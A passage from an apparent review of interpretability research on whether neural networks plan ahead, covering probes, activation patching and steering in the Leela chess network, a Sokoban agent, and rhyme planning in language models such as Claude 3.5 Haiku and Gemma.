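Here $h_y^L$ is the vector of 768 activations on square $y$ after layer $L$, $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices, and $c$ is a learned bias. Each matrix reduces a square's 768 activations to 32 numbers. The score for $y$ is the dot product of the two resulting vectors, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The probe is *bilinear* because its score is linear in each of the two squares' activations separately. A second probe of the same form then predicts which square the piece will leave.

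The team took this form from attention heads, which use it to compute how strongly one square attends to another. They had noticed that a head in layer 12 often attends from $t_1$ to $t_3$, but they trained $U$ and $V$ from scratch instead of reusing that head's weights.

Accuracy mostly rose through the network and peaked at 92% after layer 12. Random guessing among 64 squares would give 1.6%. As a stricter baseline, the team trained the same probe on a copy of Leela with random weights, and it reached 15%. Such a network still passes on some information about which pieces stand where, and the probe can learn from that which squares are likely targets. The probe's two matrices have about 49,000 weights in total, so it could learn much more by itself than a probe with 160 weights. The control shows that most of its accuracy depends on what Leela learned in training.

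It is less clear whether Leela learned to represent future moves. A trained network may represent facts about the present position, such as the squares from which a rook would give check. In a tactical puzzle, the third move often lands on such a square, so the probe might find $t_3$ even if Leela represented it only as a weak point. Probing the weaker network that failed these puzzles would help test this, because high accuracy there would mean that the square is readable without good look-ahead. The 92% also applies only to the filtered puzzles, not to ordinary positions.

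### Tokens a fixed distance ahead

Early work on language models used probes to predict the token a model would write a set number of tokens later. In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal and colleagues tried to predict several coming tokens from the activations at a single position. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, their probe could predict the model's top candidates four tokens ahead, but only from some layers. It sometimes outperformed bigram statistics, which record how often one word follows another.

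Engineers can use information about future tokens in a model's activations without knowing whether the model planned anything. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) describes a way to make an unmodified model propose several tokens at once, which speeds up generation. It cites *Future Lens* as a reason to expect this to work.

Ma and Rui measured how quickly the signal fades in ordinary text. They took 1,200 passages from The Pile, a large collection of texts for training language models, and had three models continue them. They then used linear probes to predict the token $k$ places ahead, counting a prediction as correct if the token was among the probe's top five. The baseline was to guess the most frequent tokens. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than the baseline in any layer of any model.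 The models always chose their most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the decline.

The negative result is weaker than it looks, because these probes were much harder to train than those for the DRC. A probe that chooses among all the tokens in a vocabulary needs a weight for every pair of activation and token, which comes to hundreds of millions of weights in a large model. Judging by the size of the test set, Ma and Rui had roughly 100,000 training examples, while the DRC probe had 6.8 million examples for 160 weights. Ma and Rui's probes could therefore easily have missed information that the model has.

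In rhyming couplets, by contrast, the same kind of probe could predict words much further ahead. The second line's final word comes eight tokens after the line break on average, and probes at the line break predicted it far better than probes predicted words eight tokens ahead in ordinary text. But the rhyme word in the first line could explain some of this. If that line ends in *fright*, *night* is a good guess whether or not the model has chosen a word. Ma and Rui therefore compared probes at the line break with probes at the first token of the second line, which comes after the same rhyme word. In Gemma-3, the advantage of the line break grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion one. In the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, it was not distinguishable from zero.

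Even a clear advantage can be explained without planning. The line break may attend strongly to the rhyme word and so encode its sound, without the model ever using that information later. This would fit the patching results for every model except Gemma-3-27B.

A more powerful probe doesn't solve this problem. *Internal Planning in Language Models* trained small two-layer networks to predict the model's final-layer activations at later positions from the activations at every layer and every earlier position. Its results on long-range planning were inconclusive. The paper also warns that such a probe can learn a connection between past and future that the language model itself does not compute. This was less of a worry for the DRC, where a probe with 160 weights was enough.

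### Paragraphs and story events

A model might have settled on a passage's topic but not its words. *ParaScopes* (2025), by Pochinkov and colleagues, looked for information about the next paragraph's topic in activations at the break between two paragraphs. The activations contained roughly as much of this information as one could infer from the next paragraph's first five to ten tokens. Counting tokens is a useful way to express a planning horizon because it compares the activations with a known amount of future text. However, this much information falls well short of an outline of the document.

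Some properties of a whole answer can be decoded even earlier. According to *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Dong and colleagues (2025) used the model's activations on the prompt to predict an answer's length, its number of reasoning steps and the choice of characters in a story. But a prompt that asks for a proof or a haiku already reveals much of this, so any such probe needs a baseline that uses only the prompt's text.

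Jung and colleagues built a baseline of this kind for stories. They had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each from the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model picked out 23,355 important events and labelled each as a change to a character's mind, to a relationship between characters, to the outside world, or to more than one of these. In a sample of 30 stories, a majority of three human annotators accepted 91.9% of the events. At the end of each event, they used linear probes to predict the labels of events that had not yet begun.

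As in Sokoban, some labels are much more common than others. Jung and colleagues used *average precision*, which measures how well a probe ranks the events that have a label above those that don't. A probe that gives every event the same score gets an average precision equal to the share of events with the label. For the next event, the four models' probes scored between 0.64 and 0.75, 0.19 to 0.28 above that level. They stayed significantly above it when predicting at least four events ahead, and up to nine in one model. Only a few stories were long enough to contribute at the largest distances.

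As a text-only baseline, the team fed the story so far into a separate embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, and trained the same kind of probe on that vector. Probes on the language models' own activations predicted the next event better than the baseline, by 0.04 to 0.09. From the second event on, they did not significantly outperform both versions of the baseline. Most of the four-event horizon therefore reflects what the story already suggests, such as that a quarrel will probably lead to more trouble between the same characters.

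The advantage for the next event, though small, is interesting because events were on average 344 characters apart, or about sixty words, so the probe was often predicting something several sentences away. This is far beyond the eight tokens at which Ma and Rui could no longer detect a signal for exact words. It is uncertain whether the advantage shows planning, because its size depends on the baseline. Jung and colleagues caution that the text may contain the same information in a form their embeddings did not make easy to read.

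### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A probe can beat every baseline without showing why the activations contain the information it decodes. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu et al., 2024) distinguishes two possible reasons. In *pre-caching*, the model computes information for later tokens that does not help with the present one. Ordinary training can produce this because an error on a later token also adjusts the computations it drew on at earlier positions. In *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps with the present token, and the same information happens to be useful later. For example, a model in the middle of a recipe predicts almost every word better if it represents that the text is about baking. A probe can then predict *oven* several words ahead, although the model has not prepared for that word.

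To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues used *myopic* training, in which an error on a later token could not adjust the computations at earlier positions. Later positions could still use the results of those computations, but training no longer rewarded the model for making them useful to later positions. If an ordinary model does better than a myopic one, the difference comes from pre-caching. They found clear pre-caching on an artificial task designed to require it. On natural text, the results fitted breadcrumbs better, although pre-caching increased with model size. The models they trained were small, so the results are only weak evidence about the largest models now in use.

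A probe on a finished model can't distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, because it would decode the same information in both cases. This distinction also doesn't match the one between planning and not planning. In backward planning, information about the coming rhyme word is useful for the present token, so it could count as a breadcrumb, even though backward planning is the stronger kind of planning. Pre-caching resembles forward planning without the backward part.

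Leela carries nothing over from one position to the next, so it can't pre-cache. If it represents the third move, that representation must have helped it choose the first move or evaluate the position, or be a by-product of something that did. A successful probe is therefore somewhat better evidence of look-ahead in Leela than in a language model, although a shallow feature such as "a rook here would give check" would also let the probe succeed. The DRC, by contrast, keeps its state from one step to the next, so it can store a route now and use most of it later.

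### Where to point a probe in text

Researchers can use the same basic method on language models, since training a probe requires neither recurrence nor a board. They can also use similar controls. The text embeddings of Jung and colleagues serve as a control in the same way as the raw board in Sokoban, and researchers can make a copy of a language model with random weights, as Jenner and colleagues did for Leela. Uncommon labels need the same care in language models as in game agents.

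The probe shared across squares doesn't carry over to language models, because text has no fixed place to probe. A square already has activations 40 steps before a box leaves it, but the position where a language model will write its rhyme word has none until the model reaches it. So far researchers have tried probing at line breaks, paragraph breaks and the ends of events.

The Sokoban results also suggest that a language model probe's target should not be defined by a fixed number of tokens. Probes trained to predict the DRC's action a fixed number of steps ahead found little, although other probes could decode its plan. A probe for the token eight places ahead has the same weakness. If a model represents a rhyme but not how many words will precede it, the probe would miss the plan. Labels such as "the word that ends this line" or "what the next event changes" avoid this problem, and researchers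 have been able to predict them furthest ahead.

The best of many scores is partly luck, so picking the layer with the strongest result can overstate that result. Jung and colleagues avoided this by choosing one layer per model on a separate set of validation stories before they scored the test stories. Ma and Rui picked the layer with the largest gap and reported that gap on the same 200 couplets, so their figures are probably somewhat too high.

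## Testing whether decoded plans control the moves of game agents

A probe can decode information that a network never uses, because later layers may ignore the direction in the activations that the probe reads. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on their DRC's activations to predict which box the agent would push next. It reached an F1 of 74.2%, slightly higher than the score of their probe for the agent's directions. But when they edited the activations so that the probe predicted another box, the agent's moves matched the new prediction in only 5.5% of cases.

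To show that a network acts on a plan, researchers have to change the plan and check that the moves change to match. Any large disturbance will change a network's behaviour, so they also need to compare the edit's effect with that of an equally large change unrelated to the plan.

### Forcing the DRC onto the longer route

Bush and colleagues ran this test on their two-route levels, where the agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never", which represents having no plan to go to a square, on the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector on one square to start the long route. To redirect the agent, they took this vector from the approach-direction probe and added it on the first square of the long route. To redirect a box, they took it from the push-direction probe and added it on the square where the box stood.

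They repeated the "never" edits at every game step, because the DRC keeps updating its state and could restore the short route. They stopped adding the direction vector once the agent had entered the chosen square or pushed the box off it. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar length. The table gives the success rates, averaged over five sets of vectors.

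| Layer edited | Agent route, probe vectors | Agent route, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors redirected the agent surprisingly often, probably because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the other one more attractive. Their success rate also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points for agent routes in layer 3, so some random vectors must have worked much of the time and others hardly ever. The clearest result is therefore for box routes in layer 3. Edits there succeeded less often than agent-route edits, but the probe vectors succeeded about twenty times as often as the random ones.

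The edits specified only the first step of the long route, and the agent had to work out the rest. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, a probe applied four steps later decoded a plan that followed the long route across squares they had not edited. This suggests that the agent built a new plan around the edited step, but it may also have needed little planning once it had set off, because continuing was then the obvious choice. The team also used similar edits to steer the agent towards correct solutions on levels it normally fails. Success on these levels is hard to explain as damage to the network.

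### The smallest edit that changes the plan

Adding a whole probe vector is a crude edit. If $h$ is the activation vector and $p$ is the probe's vector for some answer, the probe's score for that answer is $h \cdot p$. Adding $p$ raises the score by $\|p\|^2$, whether it was already high or very low. Taufeeque and colleagues instead set a target score $\alpha$ and looked for the smallest change to $h$ that would reach it. Moving at right angles to $p$ leaves the score the same, so the shortest way is to move along $p$, and only as far as necessary:

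$$h' = h + p\,\frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)}{\|p\|^2}$$

Suppose that the activations consist of two numbers, with $h = (1, 0)$, $p = (3, 4)$ and $\alpha = 13$. The present score is $1 \times 3 + 0 \times 4 = 3$, which is 10 too low. Since $\|p\|^2 = 9 + 16 = 25$, the edit adds $10/25 = 0.4$ times $p$:

$$h' = (1, 0) + 0.4 \times (3, 4) = (2.2,\ 1.6)$$

The new score is $2.2 \times 3 + 1.6 \times 4 = 13$, as required. Adding all of $p$ would have given $(4, 4)$ and a score of 28. If $h$ had been $(5, 0)$, its score would already have been 15, so the formula would not have changed it.

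The direction probes have five possible outputs, so the team also set the scores for the other four to zero. They tried several values of $\alpha$ for each probe and kept the one with the largest effect: 30 for box directions and 10 for agent directions. Low values often changed nothing, and high values could make the agent act at random.

They then tested the edits on hard Boxoban levels, changing the direction on the square where the box or the agent currently stood. The *average effect* is the share of edits after which the agent acted as the edited probe predicted. The *best-case effect* is the share of positions in which at least one of the three alternative directions worked.

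| Probe | F1 | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

These scores are much lower than those of Bush and colleagues, partly because the tests differed. On a two-route level, the edit points towards another complete solution, whereas on a hard level most alternative directions lead nowhere, and some push a box against a wall that the box would have to leave to reach its target. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent tended not to make such pushes even when they edited its plan. They therefore introduced the best-case measure, which excludes successes that cause one of these simple deadlocks.

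Three attempts are more likely to produce a success than one, so the rise from 49.3% to 82.5% doesn't confirm that deadlocks caused the failures. If each direction worked independently 49.3% of the time, at least one of the three would work in $1 - 0.507^3 \approx 87\%$ of positions. The same calculation for agent directions gives about 20%, close to the reported 20.7%. The best-case figure of 82.5% does show that researchers can usually redirect a box in at least one way.

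The agent may resist bad edits because it checks the consequences of a planned push, which would be a sign of the evaluation that Bush and colleagues require for planning. But a simple learned rule against pushing boxes into walls would have the same effect.

The low score for agent directions may have a different cause. In Sokoban, the pushes an agent plans largely determine where it has to walk. Editing one step of the walk leaves the planned pushes in place, and the agent may follow those instead. This would also explain why Bush and colleagues could redirect their agent so reliably. In their agent-route levels, both paths led to the region that held all the boxes and targets, so the agent could make the same pushes after either path. They also edited several squares at once. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

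Taufeeque and colleagues could lock the agent into one of two equally good plans. When they imposed a worse plan and then stopped editing, the agent usually found a better one and followed it. They suggest this happens because they edited only one square, while the surrounding squares still held information from the old plan. The DRC's filters combine neighbouring squares on every tick, so the old plan could quickly overwrite the edit. An agent that plans well should also abandon a bad plan when it can. Someone who made a single edit and checked only how the level ended might therefore wrongly conclude that the plan had no effect on the agent's actions.

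Recurrence isn't necessary for a plan to pass this kind of test. Taufeeque and colleagues report that their ResNet also causally represents its plan.

### Patching the squares of future moves in Leela

Jenner and colleagues tested Leela with activation patching instead of probe vectors. They replaced the activations of one square at a time, after one layer, with those from the altered positions described earlier, and measured how far this reduced the log odds of the correct first move.

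The square with the largest effect changed with depth. In the early layers it was the altered square, as expected, since nothing else in the input differed. In the middle layers it was the target of the third move. In the late layers it was the square where the first move lands, which Leela uses directly to compute that move's score. For the knight sacrifice on g6 described earlier, the largest effect moved from the altered square h6 to h4, where the rook will give checkmate, and then to g6.

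In layer 10, patching the third move's target reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the team took the largest effect among 61 other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the first move's target. This averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%. The comparison is strict because it tests one square chosen in advance against whichever of the 61 had the largest effect.

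Patching the square of the opponent's reply had no similar effect, and Jenner and colleagues are not sure why. The replies in these puzzles are mostly obvious, so Leela may need little information about them. Removing the best reply also may not make the first move look worse; for example, a sacrifice is no less attractive if the opponent fails to capture the piece.

These results show that Leela relies on some information stored at the third move's target square, but they don't identify that information. As in the probing experiment, it could be a shallow feature such as "a rook here would give check". To narrow this down, the team studied how information moves to and from the square.

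### One attention entry

Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of Leela's 360 attention heads in turn. L12H12, the twelfth head in layer 12, had a much larger average effect than any other. Like every head in Leela, it has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention entries, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest entry was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. The team describes this as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to the one Leela has to choose now.

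They tested this by setting that single entry to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect. Leela has about 1.5 million attention entries, so this is a surprisingly large effect for one entry. In most puzzles, though, zeroing the entry had a smaller effect, so Leela probably has other ways to pass this information back, or often needs less of it.

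### Piece-movement heads

If Leela looks ahead, it should also represent what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention patterns by hand and found heads that could help with this. In these *piece-movement heads*, squares attend to one another along the legal moves of a particular piece. The researchers counted 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread fairly evenly through the network.

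If the third move would put a rook on h4, for example, the team set to zero every attention entry that carried information *out of* h4 in the rook heads. This kept information about what a rook there would do from reaching other squares through these heads. They left the connection to the square the rook would come from, because they wanted to hide the move's consequences but not the move itself. They used only puzzles whose best line continued beyond the third move, so that there was something left to analyse.

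This reduced the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Cutting the same connections in heads for other pieces, or cutting connections from a random square in the original heads, had little effect. The result is hard to explain if Leela represents h4 only as an important square, because the effect depended on which type of piece would move there. It does not show that these heads exist for look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues expect them to have many simpler uses.

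### Longer lines of play

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves. Each player's turn counts as one move here, so the seventh move is the player's own fourth. Cruz reused the puzzles of Jenner and colleagues for the third and fifth moves. For the seventh, he collected another 2,200 puzzles with a less strict filter, because long puzzles are rare. This filter let the weaker network give the correct first move a probability of up to 20%, so a rule of thumb may help more in solving these puzzles than the others.

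The effect of patching future squares depended strongly on the type of puzzle. Cruz labelled each puzzle by the squares on which successive moves land. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on a different one, as when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece and the player then attacks elsewhere. In a 122 puzzle, the third move is the player's capture on the square the opponent has just moved to.

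For the third move, patching the target square had the strongest effect in puzzles with the pattern 112, a weaker one in 123 and the weakest in 122. Cruz found the same order for the fifth move, based on the pattern of moves three to five. Patching the fifth move's target therefore had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles but hardly any in 11233 puzzles. This suggests that Leela reuses one mechanism at different distances, although some results did not fit. In 12334 puzzles, for example, L12H12 passed information back from the third move instead of the expected fifth.

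L12H12 is also less general than its average effect suggests. Patching its output reduced the log odds by 0.73 in type 112 puzzles, the largest effect of any head on any type of three-move puzzle. No head had a strong effect in types 122 and 123. L12H12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, mattered more in some longer lines that did not.

Patching the target square of the seventh move had a small but measurable effect in most groups of puzzles. A probe could decode that square only slightly better from Leela than from a network with random weights. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. That limit applies to tactical puzzles with one clearly best line, and Leela may not look as far ahead in ordinary positions.

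### Two lines at once

Jenner and colleagues had not tested whether Leela compares several lines. To find out, Cruz looked for puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After either move, it had to give each of the next two moves in that line at least 70%. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and the main line could not end in checkmate. These criteria left 609 of about 4.06 million Lichess puzzles.

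When Cruz patched the target of the third move in either of the two lines, Leela often became more likely to play the first move of the other line. Leela therefore seems to use information about the later moves of both lines. Cruz also found that L12H12 passed information back within each line, with little exchange between the two.

This is the closest the experiments on Leela come to showing search, but it doesn't explain how Leela compares the lines. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, so anything that makes B's first move less likely will tend to make A's more likely. Leela could look ahead along each line independently and compare the results only when it computes its final probabilities. This might still count as a small search if each first move's score reflected how good its line was. The patching shows that the scores depend on later squares, but not that they reflect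 how good each line is.

The evidence is also thin. Cruz plots results for four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, and the effects were smaller than with a single line. He says he can't determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

### Forgotten puzzles

All these experiments left out most of the puzzles on which Leela's final choice was wrong. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied those puzzles and found many in which the network had ranked the right move first at an intermediate layer. To find the top-ranked move at each layer, they adapted the logit lens to Leela, removing the contributions of all later layers and passing the activations of all 64 squares through the output head.

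They call a puzzle *forgotten* if the correct move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. In one forgotten puzzle, the winning move is a rook sacrifice on g4. Its probability was 88% after layer 10 but only 12% in the final output, where a safer rook move had 40%.

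Leela has a second output, the *value head*, which estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. When Sandmann and colleagues applied it to the position after each of these two moves, it gave the sacrifice a 97.9% chance of winning and the safer move a 73.6% chance of losing. Across all forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move higher 97.0% of the time, even though Leela does not choose that move.

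Look-ahead could have failed in these puzzles, with the intermediate layers finding the right move by luck. To check, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests of Jenner and colleagues:

- Patching the third move's target again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers, though a somewhat smaller one than in solved puzzles.
- Cutting the same entry in L12H12 lowered the correct move's log odds by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the forgotten puzzles.
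- A probe decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

They also looked at puzzles in which patching revealed look-ahead and the correct move ranked first after the second-to-last layer. In 29.9% of these, cutting the L12H12 entry was enough to displace the correct move from first place, so look-ahead contributed to finding the solution in at least those cases. The network then overrode the solution, mostly at the very end. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, leaving only the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately.

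### What overrides the right move

The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela replaces the correct move with a quiet one that neither captures nor gives check. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers apply a learned preference for safe play, which would improve Leela's moves in most games but lead to the wrong move when a sacrifice wins.

To measure such preferences, they used handwritten evaluation terms from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, including one that scores the opponent's threats. They calculated how much each legal move would change a given term, then averaged these changes, weighted by Leela's move probabilities at a given layer. Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats or exposed the opponent's king, while late layers put more weight on protecting the player's own position.

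They then steered Leela against this preference. Using 10,000 positions from ordinary games, they calculated the direction in activation space that would most increase the preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They averaged this direction over positions and squares to get a single vector $\hat v$ of length 1, and changed the activations $h_s$ on every square $s$ in the same way:

$$h_s' = h_s + \alpha\, n\, \hat v$$

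Here $n$ is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer, and a negative $\alpha$ makes Leela less sensitive to threats. The best setting was $\alpha = -0.5$ at layer 13, just before the final layer. With this setting, Leela solved 519 more puzzles from a general set of 10,000, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random vectors helped much less on this set. Leela also solved 71.7% of the 8,595 forgotten puzzles not used to choose the setting.

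Making Leela more aggressive would solve some forgotten puzzles by accident, because the correct first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of them. The 71.7% therefore doesn't measure how often a preference for safety caused the error. On the general set, the same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that Leela had not solved at any layer, so it can't have been restoring a forgotten move in those.

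Sandmann and colleagues have two replies. First, three of the four safety-related terms improved Leela's play more than one would expect from their correlation with captures, checks and sacrifices. Second, in the 240 forgotten puzzles recovered by steering at layer 2, the probability of the correct move stayed close to its usual course through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared in the final layer. This fits a weaker override better than a general improvement in finding aggressive moves, though it doesn't explain how the override works.

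### Whether the training target is to blame

Leela was trained to match how often a tree search examined each move, not specifically to solve puzzles. If the search examined the safe move more often in these positions, the final layer would be doing what it was trained to do.

To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings that had produced Leela's training data. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. The training target would therefore have pushed Leela strongly towards the right answer. The second-to-last layer was closer to that target than the final layer in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles. This happened in only 7.3% of solved puzzles, so the final layer usually brings Leela closer to its target.

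The reconstruction is not exact, because an earlier network guided the searches Leela learned from. But given the 99.4% result, the target is unlikely to be the main cause. More likely, positions like these were too rare in training to correct a tendency that helped almost everywhere else. The full chess engine can correct many of these mistakes with its external search. It played the right move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it could examine 8 positions, and in 99.1% when it could examine 2,048.

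Given these puzzles, a wrong move does not show that a network failed to look ahead. Evidence that a future move influences the output also does not establish that the move decides it. Jenner and colleagues measured changes in log odds, which can be large even when the correct move has no chance of becoming the network's top choice.

### Which interventions need a square to aim at

The edits to the DRC's plan rely on a hidden state laid out like the board, because researchers have to add "push right" at the place where the box stands. The formula of Taufeeque and colleagues works for any linear probe, even without a board, so researchers could use it to change a predicted rhyme in a language model if they knew at which token the model stored the rhyme.

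The experiments on Leela's attention depend on the board to different degrees. To cut the important entry in L12H12, researchers need to know the target squares of the first and third moves. The piece-movement experiment also requires the rules of chess, since it relies on recognising heads that follow a rook's or a knight's moves, which have no obvious equivalent in text. Jenner and colleagues found that L12H12 was important by patching the output of the whole head, which doesn't require knowing any squares, but they needed the squares to work out what the head did.

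Researchers can also patch every square in turn without knowing in advance which ones matter. The board helps them interpret the results, because a large effect from patching the third move's target square points to that particular future move. They can patch every token position in a language model in the same way, but these positions all belong to existing text, so a large effect at the end of a line does not show which later word that position matters for.

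Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela by adding the same vector to all 64 squares, so they didn't have to choose which squares to edit. The drawback is that this steering can make Leela play more boldly but can't make it plan a particular move. None of these methods requires recurrence, although in the DRC researchers may have to repeat an edit at every step to stop the network from restoring its old plan.

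## Testing whether language models act on words planned in advance

To edit a plan in a language model, researchers must first find which token holds it and which activations represent the planned word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did both for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Most later tests started from their example.

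### Rabbit and habit

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, looking for a word that fit both the rhyme and the topic only when it reached the end of the line.

To see how the model arrived at *rabbit*, the researchers used a *cross-layer transcoder*, an auxiliary network that imitates the feed-forward parts of all the model's layers. It has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers named each feature based on the texts that activate it most. They then built an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and traced it back from *rabbit*.

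The graph linked the model's choice of *rabbit* to features active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, *rabbit* and *habit*. These in turn supported the features that made the model write *rabbit* at the end of the line.

An attribution graph describes an imitation of the model that has errors and leaves out how the model's attention patterns are computed, so the team also tested the result on the model itself. When they suppressed the *rabbit* features at the line break by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value, the model tended to write "His hunger was a powerful habit". A second graph, for the word *like*, showed why the words before the rhyme had changed too: the *rabbit* features supported features for comparisons, which led to "like a". In this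 couplet, the model seems to plan both forward and backward.

Lindsey and colleagues also injected features for *rabbit* and *green* in a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases, though one of the lines listed as a success for *rabbit* ends in *hare*. Hardly any of these lines would have ended that way without the injection, so it clearly worked, but some lines lead up to the word better than others. After a first line about moonlight, injecting *green* produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". After "There once was a bot named Claude", it produced "who tried to be helpful and green", where the model seems to have forced the word in.

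Finally, the team repeated the edit at different tokens, suppressing *rabbit* and *habit* and adding *green*. The edit changed the last word only when applied at the line break. This result led to most of the later disagreement, because it suggests that the model chooses its rhyme in one place.

The study doesn't establish how often the model plans words in advance. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the transcoder may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned. More generally, the team's graphs gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the cases that worked. *What's the plan?* adds that outsiders can't reproduce the findings because the model is proprietary.

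### Where open models keep the rhyme

*What's the plan?* replaced the transcoder with a much cheaper method and applied it to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. To steer a model from rhyme family $A$ to rhyme family $B$, the researchers averaged its activations at one token over 85 first lines for each family and took the difference:

$$s_{A \to B} = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_B - \bar{x}_A)$$

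They added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models, and most of them then produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

Changing the rhyme by editing activations at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of forward planning. If researchers make the activations of *fright* resemble those of *fear*, the model may behave as if the prompt had said *fear*. A model that ignored the rhyme until the end of the second line and then looked back would respond in the same way. The line break is a more informative place to intervene because it has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme there must have come from elsewhere.

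Ma and Rui compared the two sites by activation patching. They ran a model on pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as *fright* and *fear*, and copied the activations at one token from one run into the other. They then counted how often the second line rhymed with the word from the other prompt. Patching all layers at once gave these rates for the largest models and for the second-largest Gemma:

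| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time showed that only the last word mattered in early layers. Around layer 30 of 62, the last word's effect dropped sharply and the line break's effect rose, peaking at 63% at layer 33.

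To find out how the rhyme gets from the last word to the line break, Ma and Rui looked for attention heads that attend strongly from the line break to that word. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, but replacing the five strongest together, all in layers 28 and 30, produced the other rhyme 46% of the time. To isolate the path more strictly, they changed only the last word's activations, recorded the five heads' resulting outputs at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% when they replaced all the activations at the line break in the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

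The difference between the models is large enough to trust, but the exact rates are uncertain because they come from five pairs of prompts with 20 continuations each. The 95% confidence interval for the 63% rate runs from 48% to 78%.

Even in the two Gemma models, the rhyme comes from the last word of the first line as well as the line break. In Gemma2 9B, the heads that carry the rhyme into the second line attend to both tokens. *What's the plan?* reports that Gemma3 27B still rhymed well when attention to one of these tokens was blocked, and failed only when both were blocked. The paper notes that Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse activations on the last word of the first line, so Claude may have a second source too.

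The closest replication of the Claude experiment is *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which used cross-layer transcoders on open models and varied both the position and the strength of the edit. It covered seven combinations of model and transcoder and reanalysed 444 pairs of a prompt and an injected word. Editing the line break never produced the target rhyme, and features that anticipate the rhyme were not especially common at the line break. This suggests that the line break matters for planning in only a few models, though it doesn't refute the result for Claude.

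### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

A model may store a rhyme early but not use it until the last word. *What's the plan?* tested for backward planning, in which the planned rhyme affects the words before it, by removing the first line and the final word and having the model predict the missing word. All 23 models chose a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance. After steering towards a new rhyme family, they chose that family about as often as they had chosen the original one before steering. In one example, steering Gemma2 9B towards *-ight* changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines diverge at *bathed*, four words before the rhyme.

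The preparation may begin late in the line. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads accounted for most of the effect of steering. The researchers tested this in four couplets, at the point where the steered and unsteered lines diverge. Giving only these two heads the outputs they have under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of its effect on the next token. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affect the choice of word only towards the end of the second line.

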